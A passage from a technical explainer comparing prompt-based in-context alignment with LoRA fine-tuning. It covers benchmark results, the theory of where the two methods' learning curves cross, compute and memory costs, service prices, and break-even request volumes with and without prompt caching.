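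Fine-tuning consistently scored higher than prompting on the second turn, with both models. More training examples raised the fine-tuned models' second-turn scores, and Mistral's nearly reached the level of the instruct model. More demonstrations lowered the prompted models' scores to below those of the base models with no demonstrations. SkillMix contains only single exchanges, so neither method's examples included follow-up questions. The fine-tuned models still handled follow-up questions, but the prompted models apparently copied the style of the demonstrations too closely.

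Better examples might reduce that lead. Two-turn demonstrations raised the prompted Llama model's second-turn score by more than a point, but Zhao and colleagues did not fine-tune on two-turn examples for comparison. Fine-tuning would probably benefit from them too, since LIMA improved greatly with only 30 multi-turn conversations.

A separate measurement gives a hint about why the methods differ. Zhao and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-v0.2 25 SkillMix requests with their answers and compared the base model's token probabilities with those of three adapted versions. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

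$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero when two models give every possible next token $i$ the same probability. With URIAL's prompt, the divergence was large for the first few tokens of an answer and then dropped to almost zero. After fine-tuning it never dropped to zero, even with only three training examples, and 4,000 examples produced a larger shift. A prompt seems to change how an answer begins and leave the rest to the base model, while fine-tuning changes the predictions all the way through. The larger change did not produce better first answers at small sizes. It may still help later in a conversation, when the model is far from any opening that the demonstrations resemble.

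The quality of the examples affects both methods. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with random examples from Evol-Instruct-70k, an older dataset behind the WizardLM models. Both methods did much worse than with SkillMix at every size, on both base models and on both turns. As prompts, three random Evol-Instruct examples did worse than URIAL's three, while three SkillMix examples matched URIAL on Mistral and beat it on Llama. In fine-tuning, the weaker data hurt Llama less than Mistral, perhaps because a better pre-trained model can partly compensate for poor examples.

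A weak dataset can still contain excellent examples. In a search of Evol-Instruct for demonstrations to add to URIAL's three, the best two brought Mistral's first-turn score to 7.69. The same kind of search in SkillMix reached 7.52 at best, and the search probably inflates both figures. Still, a developer can pick five good demonstrations from a mediocre collection, but probably can't find 2,000 good training examples in one.

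### How far the result applies to LoRA

Zhao and colleagues almost certainly used full fine-tuning rather than LoRA. Their detailed list of training settings includes no rank, $\alpha$ or choice of layers. Their learning rates, 0.000002 for Mistral and 0.000004 for Llama, are also far too low for ordinary LoRA training. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) used 0.001 for LoRA on Llama-2-7B, which is at least 250 times as high. An adapter that starts at zero would hardly change the model in 12 steps at the lower rates, yet the run with three examples changed the model's probabilities noticeably.

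The result should mostly carry over to LoRA, since LoRA matches full fine-tuning on chat data of this size when the settings are right. Even a rank-1 adapter should have enough capacity for all 4,000 SkillMix examples. If 250 of them fit in Llama-3.1's window of 128,000 tokens, the full set comes to at most about 2 million tokens.

LoRA could do worse than these curves suggest for two reasons. It suffers more from large batches, so the batches of 128 that Zhao and colleagues used for their larger sets would be a poor choice. On small sets, the adapter has only a dozen or so steps to grow from zero, and the best learning rate for such short runs is uncertain. This uncertainty matters because the choice between prompting and fine-tuning is closest at 3 to 50 examples.

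A decisive test would put the same chat examples into a prompt and into a LoRA adapter, then measure instruction following and safety. None of the main comparisons does this. Zhao and colleagues used the same chat examples for both methods but probably didn't fine-tune with LoRA. Huang and colleagues trained QLoRA adapters on 1,000 or 56,000 examples, while the URIAL prompt had only three. Bertsch and colleagues used LoRA and gave both methods equal data, but they tested a different kind of task.

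### LoRA against prompting in classification

Bertsch and colleagues asked models to classify short texts. In one of their five datasets, Banking-77, each text is a customer's message to a bank, such as "My physical card is not working", and the model must choose one of 77 labels. The examples are 20 to 30 tokens long, so around 2,000 fit in the prompt of a version of Llama-2-7B with an 80,000-token window.

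Prompting kept improving with many more examples here than it does in chat. Going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised this model's accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points. The table gives the best accuracy on each dataset for the original Llama-2-7B, whose 4,096-token window holds 100 to 162 examples, and for the long-context version.

| Dataset | Labels | Short window, random examples | Long window, random examples | Long window, retrieved examples |
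|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3% | 90.0% | 94.3% |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4% | 77.2% | 83.9% |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9% | 87.5% | 89.6% |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4% | 88.1% | 94.0% |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9% | 89.3% | 93.8% |

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on varying numbers of examples from the same datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Prompting generally beat LoRA when examples were few. On most datasets, LoRA never caught up with the longest prompts, even with more examples. Full fine-tuning gave the best results on most datasets, but only with far more examples than fit in a prompt. On Clinic-150, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting with the same number of examples.

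The software tested the fine-tuned model after each of 30 passes and kept the version with the highest accuracy on the test set itself, which favoured fine-tuning. Prompting had no such advantage, so its lead on small sets is more convincing. But the design also favoured prompting, because the prompted models wrote out the label's name, while the fine-tuned models used a new output layer with one score per label. With 10 examples from Banking-77, at least 67 of the labels have no example. A prompted model can still choose one of these by its name, such as "card not working", but the new output layer started with only the first token of each name. Each test had only 250 items, so differences of two or three points mean little.

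It is also fair to ask whether LoRA was at its best, given what Thinking Machines Lab and others found a year later. Bertsch and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Bertsch and colleagues | Compared with the later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 8 | Ample for this amount of data |
| Multiplier on $BA$ | 4 | The same as Thinking Machines Lab's at rank 8 |
| Batch size | 32 | Small enough to avoid most of LoRA's penalty |
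| Learning rate | 0.001 | Tuned on Banking-77 only, then used for all five datasets |
| Layers with adapters | Not stated | Attention-only adapters would have done worse |

A rank of 8 is more than enough because each label carries little information. Choosing one of 151 labels takes at most 7.2 bits, so the labels for the 15,250 training examples in Clinic-150 contain at most about 110,000 bits. A rank-8 adapter on two attention matrices in each of the model's 32 layers has about 4 million weights, which can store about 8 million bits.

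With so much spare capacity, LoRA should have matched full fine-tuning on the larger sets, so its worse performance there is suspicious. The gap could be due to a poor learning rate on four of the datasets, or to placing adapters only on the attention matrices, which was common practice at the time. With better settings, LoRA would probably have beaten prompting on more of the datasets once it had thousands of examples. Better settings are less likely to change the result for small sets, because full fine-tuning also did worse than prompting there.

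Earlier studies cited by Bertsch and colleagues had found the opposite for small sets of examples. Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuned OPT models generally beat prompted ones given the same 16 examples. Liu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning did better, using 20 to 70 examples. Their training method, T-Few, starts from a model that has had an extra stage of pre-training. Bertsch and colleagues accept that such methods might close the gap between fine-tuning and prompting.

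Prompting may suit classification so well because of how the model uses a long prompt. Bertsch and colleagues changed the attention pattern so that each demonstration could attend only to those in the first block of 50 and in its own and neighbouring blocks, while the test message could still attend to all of them. With 500 demonstrations from Banking-77, accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 77.5%, which suggests that the model hardly needed to read the demonstrations in light of one another. They conclude that the model mostly finds the demonstrations that resemble the new message and uses their labels, and learns little about the general boundary between categories.

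A customer's message that a payment is still pending will usually have a close match among 2,000 earlier messages. A request for a travel blog post probably won't have one among 200 random chat examples, and even a close match would not contain the answer. This would explain why more demonstrations keep helping in classification, while in chat the gains level off after 10 to 30. It also means that prompting's success against LoRA in classification is weak evidence of how the two compare for assistants.

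### Learning patterns and facts that are new to the model

In chat, both methods mostly bring out abilities that the model already has. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, removed the advantage of prior knowledge by inventing small languages. In one, the words are digits and a grammar determines their order. One rule replaces a symbol with either "3 1" or "1 2 3", each with probability 0.5. Applying such rules repeatedly produces a string whose grammar no model has learned before.

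Ghosh and colleagues gave 18 base models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, the same strings either as training data or in the prompt. The prompt contained only the strings, so the results did not depend on how well the models followed instructions. The researchers fine-tuned for 50 passes and used the result from the best pass. For prompting, they tried repeating the strings up to 16 times and again used the best result, which came from a single copy.

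To score the models, they took correct new strings $s$ and made incorrect ones $s'$ by changing a single token. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which here is equal to

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(\text{loss}(s) < \text{loss}(s')\big)$$

This score is the probability that a model assigns a higher probability to a random correct string than to a random incorrect one. A model that has learned nothing about the grammar scores about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

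Given the same number of training strings, fine-tuning beat prompting in most models, and its lead grew with more examples. Prompting came close in only a few, including Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Fine-tuning on 512 strings brought every model above 0.99. With prompts of up to 32 strings, the average for a model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Prompting also depended more on the choice of symbols. It did much worse when the researchers replaced the digits with tokens that were rare in pre-training, though the grammar was the same.

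Surprisingly, Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which prompting beat fine-tuning in chat, was among the worst at learning a grammar from its prompt, scoring below 0.6. Evidently a model can be good at picking up an assistant's style from a prompt even if it is bad at learning new rules from one. This fits the idea that models mostly use chat demonstrations to select among abilities they already have.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested the models on languages that differed by one to five rules from the one they had learned. Fine-tuning lost its lead, and both methods did well on the closest language and poorly on the rest. The tie may not hold in ordinary language, because the researchers found that fine-tuning generalised better on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They used only full fine-tuning and note that methods like LoRA might lead to different conclusions.

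Prompting has a clearer advantage when the model must reason from new facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) built datasets of facts that could not have been in the pre-training data. They gave models some of the facts, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and tested different kinds of generalisation. Fine-tuning sometimes generalised surprisingly narrowly, and prompting did better in some of the tests.

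Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a sentence saying that one invented company bought another. The model may learn to complete that sentence but fail when a user asks who owns the second company. If the sentence is in its prompt, the model can work out the answer. Lampinen and colleagues used this difference to improve fine-tuning on several of their datasets and on other benchmarks. They added to the training data the inferences that a model can draw when the facts are in its prompt.

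An assistant might need this kind of reasoning to answer questions about a company's products or rules, but its tone does not depend on it. A developer with a few pages of such facts has good reason to put them in the prompt, even after fine-tuning the model for style.

The two methods also appear to work differently inside the model. *IA2*, a paper on improving supervised fine-tuning, found that they produce distinct patterns of activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar difference in the models' predictions. They measured how closely the strings that were hard for a prompted model to predict matched those that were hard for a fine-tuned one. The match was moderate with few examples and tended to weaken with more, as both methods learned the language better.

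### Searching for better instructions

So far, both methods have learned from example answers. A developer who has no good answers but can score a model's attempts could instead use reinforcement learning or search for a prompt that scores well. *GEPA* (2025) compares these options. GEPA is a program that lets a language model try a task, has it explain what went wrong, uses the explanation to rewrite the instructions, and repeats the process with the new instructions.

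GRPO is a common reinforcement learning method that adjusts a model's weights according to the score of each attempt. Across six tasks, GEPA outperformed GRPO by an average of 6%, and by up to 20%, with as little as one thirty-fifth of the attempts. GRPO made 24,000, so in the best case GEPA needed fewer than 700.

The paper's explanation is that language carries more information than a score. A score may show only that an answer was wrong, while a written reflection can identify the faulty step. The comparison should change little whether GRPO trained a LoRA adapter or every weight, since LoRA matched full fine-tuning in Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement learning experiment.

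GEPA's results measure accuracy on tasks such as competition mathematics, where a program can check the answer. They don't measure alignment, which involves qualities such as kindness and tact that can't be checked against an answer key. GEPA also learns instructions, whereas URIAL relies on demonstrations. In Huang and colleagues' tests on base models, rules alone did almost nothing, so instructions found by search may need a model that already follows instructions. Still, a hand-written prompt probably achieves less than prompting can, and Zhao and colleagues' search for better demonstrations also suggests this.

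### Why the learning curves cross

Prompting tends to work better with few examples and fine-tuning with many, so their learning curves cross. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) offers a theory of when this happens. It measures what a method has learned by how many bits the method saves in predicting a held-out answer. Saving 1 bit means doubling the probability assigned to the correct answer.

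Let $D$ be the examples, $Q$ the new text to predict, and $Z$ whatever the method keeps from the examples. For prompting, $Z$ is the internal state that the model computes from its prompt, and for fine-tuning it is the new weights. The average saving is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}] = I(Q;Z) + \text{KL}_0 - \text{dec}$$

The first term is the information that $Z$ contains about the new text. The second, which Chlon and Huang call prior repair, is the gain from correcting the model's general expectations about what sort of text comes next. A context can provide this gain even if it contains nothing about the particular question. The last term, the decoding loss, is the part of the possible gain that the model misses because it uses the information in $Z$ poorly.

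The curves can cross because a prompt has a fixed maximum length. If $D_w$ is the part of the data that fits in the context window, prompting can gain at most $I(Q;D_w) + \text{KL}_0$. Extra examples cannot help prompting once the window is full, but fine-tuning can keep learning from them until the weights run out of capacity.

Chlon and Huang tested this with a transformer of about 104,000 weights, trained to solve regression problems from examples in its context. They limited its context to the last 8 or the last 16 examples, and the gain from these examples stopped rising once the window was full. Fine-tuning gained 0.9 bits with 32 examples and 10.7 bits with 1,024, close to the maximum possible gain of 11.5 bits. Fine-tuning overtook the 8-example window at 128 examples and the 16-example window at 256. When all the examples fitted in the window, every fine-tuning schedule they tried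 made the model worse.

That last result is probably due partly to the model, which was built to learn from its context and did so almost perfectly. With GPT-2, a general language model from 2019, fine-tuning did better even when the whole context fitted in the prompt. After reading four passages of text, GPT-2 predicted new passages 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token worse than a version fine-tuned on the same four. Since all the information was in the prompt, under the theory this difference is decoding loss, meaning that GPT-2 failed to use what it had read.

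The distinction helps explain the chat results, though applying it takes some guesswork because judges' scores are not measured in bits. A few demonstrations can show a base model that it should answer requests clearly and completely, which is mostly prior repair. Both methods can learn this from very little data, which would explain why they start out level on Mistral. After that, a random chat example contains little information about the next user's request, and further gains are slow.

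A full context window might explain the result on Mistral, where the curves separated when the prompt ran out of space. It can't fully explain the result on Llama-3.1-8B, whose prompted score levelled off at 20 to 30 examples even though the window had room for more than 200. It also doesn't explain the second turn, where fine-tuning was ahead with only three examples. In those cases, the prompted model seems to have made poor use of the examples it had. If so, longer context windows alone will not make prompting match fine-tuning, but base models that learn better from their prompts might.

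The theory does not predict where the curves will cross for a particular assistant, because nobody knows the sizes of the three terms for chat data. Chlon and Huang therefore also provide a way to find the better method by experiment. For each held-out request $j$, the developer computes $\Delta_j$, the number of extra bits that the fine-tuned model needs to predict the reference answer compared with the prompted one. The software then places imaginary bets on the prompted model, starting with a stake of 1:

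$$E_t = \prod_{j \le t}\left(1 + \lambda_j \frac{\Delta_j}{c}\right)$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the share of the stake at risk, and $c$ limits how much one answer can count against the prompt. If prompting is no better, the stake has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever growing to 40. A stake that reaches 40 is therefore good evidence for prompting, and the developer can stop at once. A second series of bets is placed on fine-tuning. In 64,000 trials with GPT-2, the procedure picked the better method 61,948 times and the worse one 4 times, and reached no decision in the rest.

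Ghosh and colleagues would object to comparing the methods by loss. They argue that the losses are not comparable, because fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting changes the input, and that when loss falls on correct strings, it can also fall on slightly wrong ones. Chlon and Huang's comparison seems sound for deciding which method better predicts the reference answers, because both methods must spread the same total probability over all possible answers. But a developer wants to know which method writes better answers, and O'Neill and colleagues' results show that loss can get worse without the answers getting worse.

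## What does each method cost to set up?

Training a LoRA adapter on 1,000 example answers costs a few dollars of computing time for a model with about 9 billion weights. Paying people to write those answers can cost thousands of dollars. Writing a prompt by hand takes a few hours, but a systematic search for a better one can use as much computation as training the adapter. LoRA saves most of the memory that full fine-tuning needs, but at most a third of the computation.

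### Computation per token

Training on a token takes a forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, and a backward pass, which computes how each weight affects the loss. Thinking Machines Lab counts the operations for a single weight matrix $W$ with input $x$ and output $y$. A bar over a symbol means the gradient of the loss with respect to that quantity.

| Calculation | Purpose | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
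|---|---|---|---|
| $y = Wx$ | Compute the output | Yes | Yes |
| $\bar{x} = W^T\bar{y}$ | Pass the error signal back to earlier layers | Yes | Yes |
| $\bar{W} = \bar{y}x^T$ | Find how to change $W$ | Yes | No |

Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or $2N$ operations for a model with $N$ weights. Full fine-tuning does all three and so takes $6N$ operations per token. LoRA never changes $W$, so it skips the last one. It can't skip the second, because the adapters in earlier layers learn from the error signal that passes back through $W$. LoRA also does all three calculations for its own $N_A$ adapter weights, which brings its total to

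$$4N + 6N_A$$

A rank-16 LoRA adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 44 million weights. Training it takes about 32 billion operations per token, or 67% of the 48 billion needed for full fine-tuning. At rank 256, the adapter has 700 million weights and the share rises to 75%.

The count leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which can be a large part of the work on long texts. LoRA does not reduce them because they involve no weights. Many training programs also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. This adds a forward pass to both methods, raising the totals to $8N$ for full fine-tuning and slightly over $6N$ for LoRA, so LoRA saves only about a quarter.

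Fine-tuning on a small set of examples takes little compute. LIMA's 1,000 examples contain about 750,000 tokens, so three passes over a set that size would process about 2.25 million. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would need about 12 minutes to make those passes with LoRA on an 8-billion-weight model, and about 18 minutes with full fine-tuning.

### Does LoRA need more steps?

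LoRA saves a third of the computation only if it learns as much from each step as full fine-tuning does. Thinking Machines Lab found that it does on instruction data. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) reported a different result on a harder task, which was to give the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. It trained Qwen3-0.6B first on problems that required looking only a few steps ahead, and moved to harder ones whenever accuracy reached 98%.

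Full fine-tuning reached the target difficulty in 27,575 steps. LoRA needed 43,125 steps at rank 8 (1.56 times as many) and 31,200 at rank 64 (1.13 times). At rank 8, LoRA used 0.95 times as much total computation as full fine-tuning, and at rank 64 it used 0.85 times as much.

Rank 8 used slightly less computation overall than full fine-tuning. It took 1.56 times as many steps at two-thirds of the computation per token, which should have made its total slightly higher, but most of the extra steps came early, when the problems were short. A quarter of the way to the target difficulty, it had used almost twice as much computation as full fine-tuning.

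Huang, Nickell and colleagues ran each condition only once and call the ratios approximate. The comparison may also put LoRA at a disadvantage. They apparently used the same learning rate for both methods, although LoRA usually needs one about 10 times as high, and LoRA performs poorly with batches the size of theirs (768 examples). The model also had to learn a difficult skill, whereas an assistant mostly needs to learn how to present what it already knows. For chat data, a saving close to a third is the better guess.

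### Memory

LoRA saves much more memory than computation. Full fine-tuning has to keep the weights, a gradient for every weight, and the state of the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into adjustments, in memory. The usual optimiser, Adam, stores two running averages for each weight, and training software often adds a more precise copy of the weight. These three numbers take 4 bytes each, or 12 bytes per weight. The working copy of the weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, bringing the total to 16 bytes per weight. This matches Li and colleagues' rule of thumb of about 16 GB per billion weights.

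For an 8-billion-weight model and a rank-16 adapter, the budget in gigabytes is roughly as follows:

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Adapter weights | | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gradients | 16 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Optimiser state | 96 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 128 | 16.7 | 4.7 |

QLoRA needs slightly more than this in practice, because the software also stores scaling factors for the rounded weights and usually leaves some layers at 16 bits.

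All three methods also need memory for activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass. LoRA still has to store most of them, because the gradient for its matrix $A$ depends on the same input $x$ as the gradient for $W$. Activations grow with the batch size and the length of the examples, so for long examples they can easily take more memory than everything in the QLoRA column combined.

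In the original LoRA experiments on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the memory needed for fine-tuning from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, according to Li and colleagues. The frozen weights alone take 350 GB at 2 bytes each, so almost any further saving had to come from storing them in fewer bits, as QLoRA later did. The 1.2 TB for full fine-tuning is less than half the 2.8 TB that the rule of thumb would give, so the memory needed depends heavily on how the software stores its state.

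Thinking Machines Lab estimates that full fine-tuning usually requires about ten times as many GPUs as running the same model, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. A developer who can run a model on their own hardware can therefore usually train an adapter for it too.

### The price of a training run

In *FinLoRA*, Wang, Patel and colleagues (2025) report the cost of adapting Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to financial tasks. They used four NVIDIA A5000 GPUs with 24 GB of memory each. The total of 96 GB is too little for full fine-tuning by the budget above. They trained nine adapters, for different groups of tasks, with each of four LoRA methods, and report a single time and a single cost for each method.

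| Method | Hours on four GPUs | GPU-hours | Cost at $0.26 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLoRA | 14.1 | 56.4 | $14.66 |
| rsLoRA | 14.5 | 58.0 | $15.11 |
| LoRA | 14.9 | 59.6 | $15.50 |
| DoRA | 15.9 | 63.6 | $16.54 |

rsLoRA scales the adapter differently, and DoRA trains the size and direction of each weight column separately. The small differences in time between methods say little about QLoRA's speed. Its adapters had rank 4 and the others rank 8, and the other methods also stored the frozen weights in reduced precision, at 8 bits.

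Commercial services were much more expensive. Wang and colleagues paid $162 to fine-tune Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and estimated $312 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. However, the figure for their own runs depends on a very low GPU rental price. At $1 per GPU-hour, those runs would have cost about $56 to $64.

A developer without GPUs can use a paid service that trains adapters on open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* lists the company's rates for late 2026. The last column below shows the cost, at those rates, of three passes over 1,000 examples with 750,000 tokens.

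| Model | Type | Price per million training tokens | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Instruct | $0.44 | $0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base | Base | $1.18 | $2.65 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Base | $1.46 | $3.29 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Instruct | $4.10 | $9.23 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Instruct | $32.00 | $72.00 |

Prices are only loosely related to the amount of computation. Qwen3.5-9B-Base costs more than three times as much as Qwen3-8B, which is almost the same size. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base is cheaper than Qwen3.5-9B-Base because it uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token. On the developer's own hardware, it would still need memory for all 35 billion.

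One run is rarely enough, since a poor learning rate can easily spoil the result. Trying six learning rates on Qwen3.5-9B-Base would cost about $20. A larger dataset also costs more to train on. Zhao and colleagues made 15 passes over the 4,000 SkillMix examples, which would cost up to $44 at the same price.

### The example answers

Training is so cheap that the examples usually cost more. Their cost depends mostly on who or what writes them. If a skilled writer earns $40 an hour and takes half an hour to write a 450-word answer, 1,000 answers would take 500 hours and cost $20,000, thousands of times the price of the training run.

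LIMA needed much less writing than that, because its creators wrote only 200 of the examples. On the same assumptions, those 200 examples would cost $4,000, plus the time spent selecting the rest. URIAL's three demonstrations would cost $60, or $600 if each went through ten drafts.

A language model can write the answers for far less. The 4,000 SkillMix examples total at most 2 million tokens. Generating them through Thinking Machines Lab's service would cost about $11 with Qwen3.8-27B and $50 with Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The real cost would be higher because the developer also pays for the instructions to the model, any reasoning it writes before answering, and discarded answers. But it would probably still be well below the cost of 200 human-written answers.

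Synthetic data can be good, as the results with SkillMix show. But synthetic answers pass on the style and mistakes of the model that wrote them, so someone should still read a sample. If a suitable public dataset exists, the developer may not need to pay for examples.

### Searching for a better prompt

URIAL's prefix costs nothing to set up if used as published. Zhao and colleagues got better results on MT-Bench by searching for demonstrations to add, but that search is expensive because every candidate prompt needs its own test. Trying 100 candidates on the first turn of 80 conversations takes 8,000 answers and 8,000 judgements to find just the fourth demonstration.

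The cost of that first round depends on the length of the texts. Assume that each prompt has 1,600 tokens (URIAL's prefix, one more demonstration and the question) and each answer 400. Assume also that the judge reads 800 tokens and writes 150 for each mark. At the hosted service's prices, the round would cost:

| Part of the search | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 12.8 million | 3.2 million | $6 |
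| Judgements by Qwen3.8-27B | 6.4 million | 1.2 million | $11 |
| Or judgements by Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 6.4 million | 1.2 million | $68 |

The total is about $18 with the cheaper judge and $75 with the more expensive one. Later rounds cost less because they test fewer candidates.

A search like this therefore costs about as much as training adapters at six learning rates. It can also use more computation than a single training run. Reading or writing a token takes one forward pass, or $2N$ operations, so the 16 million tokens in the answers take about 3.6 times the computation of the LoRA run on 2.25 million tokens. If the server reuses the computation for each candidate's prefix, the search and the LoRA run take about the same amount.

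Some searches are more efficient than the one here, which used 8,000 answers. GEPA needed fewer than 800 attempts in its best case, though the instructions it finds may not suit a base model.

The developer can also skip the search, pick a few examples by hand and test them once on 80 questions. This may be the better choice, since even random SkillMix examples did at least as well as URIAL's own on the first turn.

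### Who can use each method

A developer can prompt a model through any interface that accepts text, but training an adapter requires the model's weights or a service that fine-tunes the model. This is a large advantage for prompting with instruct models, since many of the strongest are available only through a text interface.

The advantage nearly disappears with a base model, because companies with closed models rarely let customers use the base versions. Zhao and colleagues could test URIAL on GPT-4-Base only because OpenAI gave them access. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired services, gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002, one of the company's older base models. In-context alignment of a base model therefore usually requires open weights, which also make LoRA possible.

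Access to fine-tuning of closed models is shrinking too. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages:

- Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start.
- Since 2 July 2026, only customers that have used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days can create new training jobs.
- From 6 January 2027, no customer will be able to create them.

Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October 2026.

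Wang and colleagues paid Google to fine-tune Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite in 2025. A limited search did not show whether Google, Anthropic or Mistral offers fine-tuning of its current closed models as of late 2026.

Open-weight models are still widely available for training. Thinking Machines Lab's service offers OpenAI's GPT-OSS models at $0.40 to $0.74 per million training tokens for the standard context length. But only two of the models it lists are base models, both from the Qwen3.5 family. The company retired Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-8B-Base from the service in June 2026, though developers who have downloaded the weights of these models can still train them on other hardware.

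### The time each revision takes

A change to a prompt takes effect with the next request. If an assistant must stop giving medical dosages, the developer can add a rule or a demonstration in a few minutes and test the result. With LoRA, the developer has to write or generate examples of the new behaviour, add them to the dataset and train again. Training may take minutes for 1,000 examples, but it took 14 to 16 hours in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Preparing the new examples can easily take longer than the training.

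Both methods need retesting after every change, with the same number of test answers, because a new demonstration or a new set of examples can alter answers unrelated to the problem it was meant to fix. Prompting therefore has its greatest advantage early in a project, when the developer is still deciding how the assistant should behave and may revise it several times a day.

If the developer replaces the base model, they have to train a new adapter, because an adapter works only with the model it was trained on. They can reuse the old training examples. They can copy a prompt to the new model unchanged, but they may have to search for demonstrations again, which can cost more than training a new adapter.

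## What does each method cost per request, and when does fine-tuning pay for itself?

If the server reprocesses URIAL's prefix for every request, LoRA makes up for its training computation after about 3,600 requests. Prompt caching, which lets the server reuse its work on the prefix, raises this break-even point to between 35,000 and 430,000 requests. Including the cost of the example answers can raise it to millions. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the two methods produce equally good answers and that the developer merges the adapter into the model. An unmerged adapter can slow generation more than a short cached prefix does, in which case fine-tuning may never break even.

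### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

To answer a request, a server first processes all the prompt's tokens together (prefill). It then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding), because each token depends on the ones before it. Both stages take about $2N$ operations per token for a model with $N$ weights, but they use the GPU differently.

*PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026) explains that arithmetic speed limits how fast a GPU reads the prefix, while memory speed limits how fast it generates the answer. The GPU has to fetch each weight from memory before using it. A 16-bit weight occupies 2 bytes and is used in 2 operations per token, so the GPU does about one operation per byte fetched for each token it processes at the same time. An NVIDIA H100 can do 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Reading a 1,011-token prefix involves about 1,011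 operations per byte, which keeps the GPU busy. Generating a single answer involves only about one, so the GPU spends most of its time waiting for memory. Servers therefore generate many answers at once, using each fetched weight for all of them.

Suppose a user's request has 50 tokens and the answer has 250. That answer length is typical for URIAL, whose answers averaged 155 to 200 words, depending on the model and the number of demonstrations. Without a prefix, the server processes 300 tokens. URIAL's 1,011-token prefix raises the total to 1,311, more than four times the computation. The delay grows less than the computation, because a model processes input more efficiently than it generates output. An 8-billion-weight model on a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would process the prefix in about 0.16 seconds.

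### The break-even volume without caching

LoRA training takes about $4N$ operations per token, so training on $T$ tokens takes $4NT$. A prefix of $P$ tokens adds $2NP$ operations to each request. After $V$ requests the two costs are equal:

$$V \cdot 2NP = 4NT \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{2T}{P}$$

Model size cancels out. With three passes over 1,000 examples of 600 tokens each, $T$ is 1.8 million. URIAL's prefix has 1,011 tokens, so fine-tuning breaks even after about 3,560 requests.

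An assistant with 1,000 requests a day would reach the break-even volume of about 3,500 requests in four days, and one with 20 a day would reach it in six months. If the training software repeats the forward pass to save memory, the break-even volume rises to about 5,300. Without that repetition, training at six learning rates to find the best one raises it to about 21,000.

### What prompt caching saves

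In each attention layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. For each later token, it computes a third list, the query, and compares it with the earlier keys to determine how much of each value to use. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it, so later text never changes them. The server stores them in the KV cache so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

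Prompt caching stores the keys and values of a prefix so that later requests can reuse them. It works for URIAL because every prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, which isn't the case when demonstrations are retrieved for each request. If requests are rare, the server may delete the cache between them to make room for other work, and it then has to process the whole prefix again.

With the prefix in the cache, the server no longer reads it, but every generated token still has to attend to it. In a model with $L$ layers and queries of total width $d$, comparing a query with $P$ keys takes $2dP$ operations per layer, and combining the values takes another $2dP$. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so URIAL's prefix adds

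$$4LdP = 4 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 1{,}011 \approx 0.53 \text{ billion}$$

operations per generated token. The model's weights account for 16 billion, so the overhead is 3.3%. For answers of $G$ tokens, the break-even volume becomes

$$V = \frac{4NT}{4LdPG} = \frac{NT}{LdPG}$$

or about 430,000 requests at 250 tokens per answer. The tokens of the user's own request also attend to the prefix. Including 50 of those lowers the figure to about 360,000.

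The following table shows the same calculation for other prefixes. The first and third rows are versions of URIAL with one and eight demonstrations, which Lin and colleagues tested. The last row adds 30 demonstrations of 600 tokens each to the standard prefix.

| Prefix | Tokens | Break-even without caching | Extra computation per generated token, cached | Break-even with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
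| URIAL, 1 demonstration | 543 | 6,600 | 1.8% | 810,000 |
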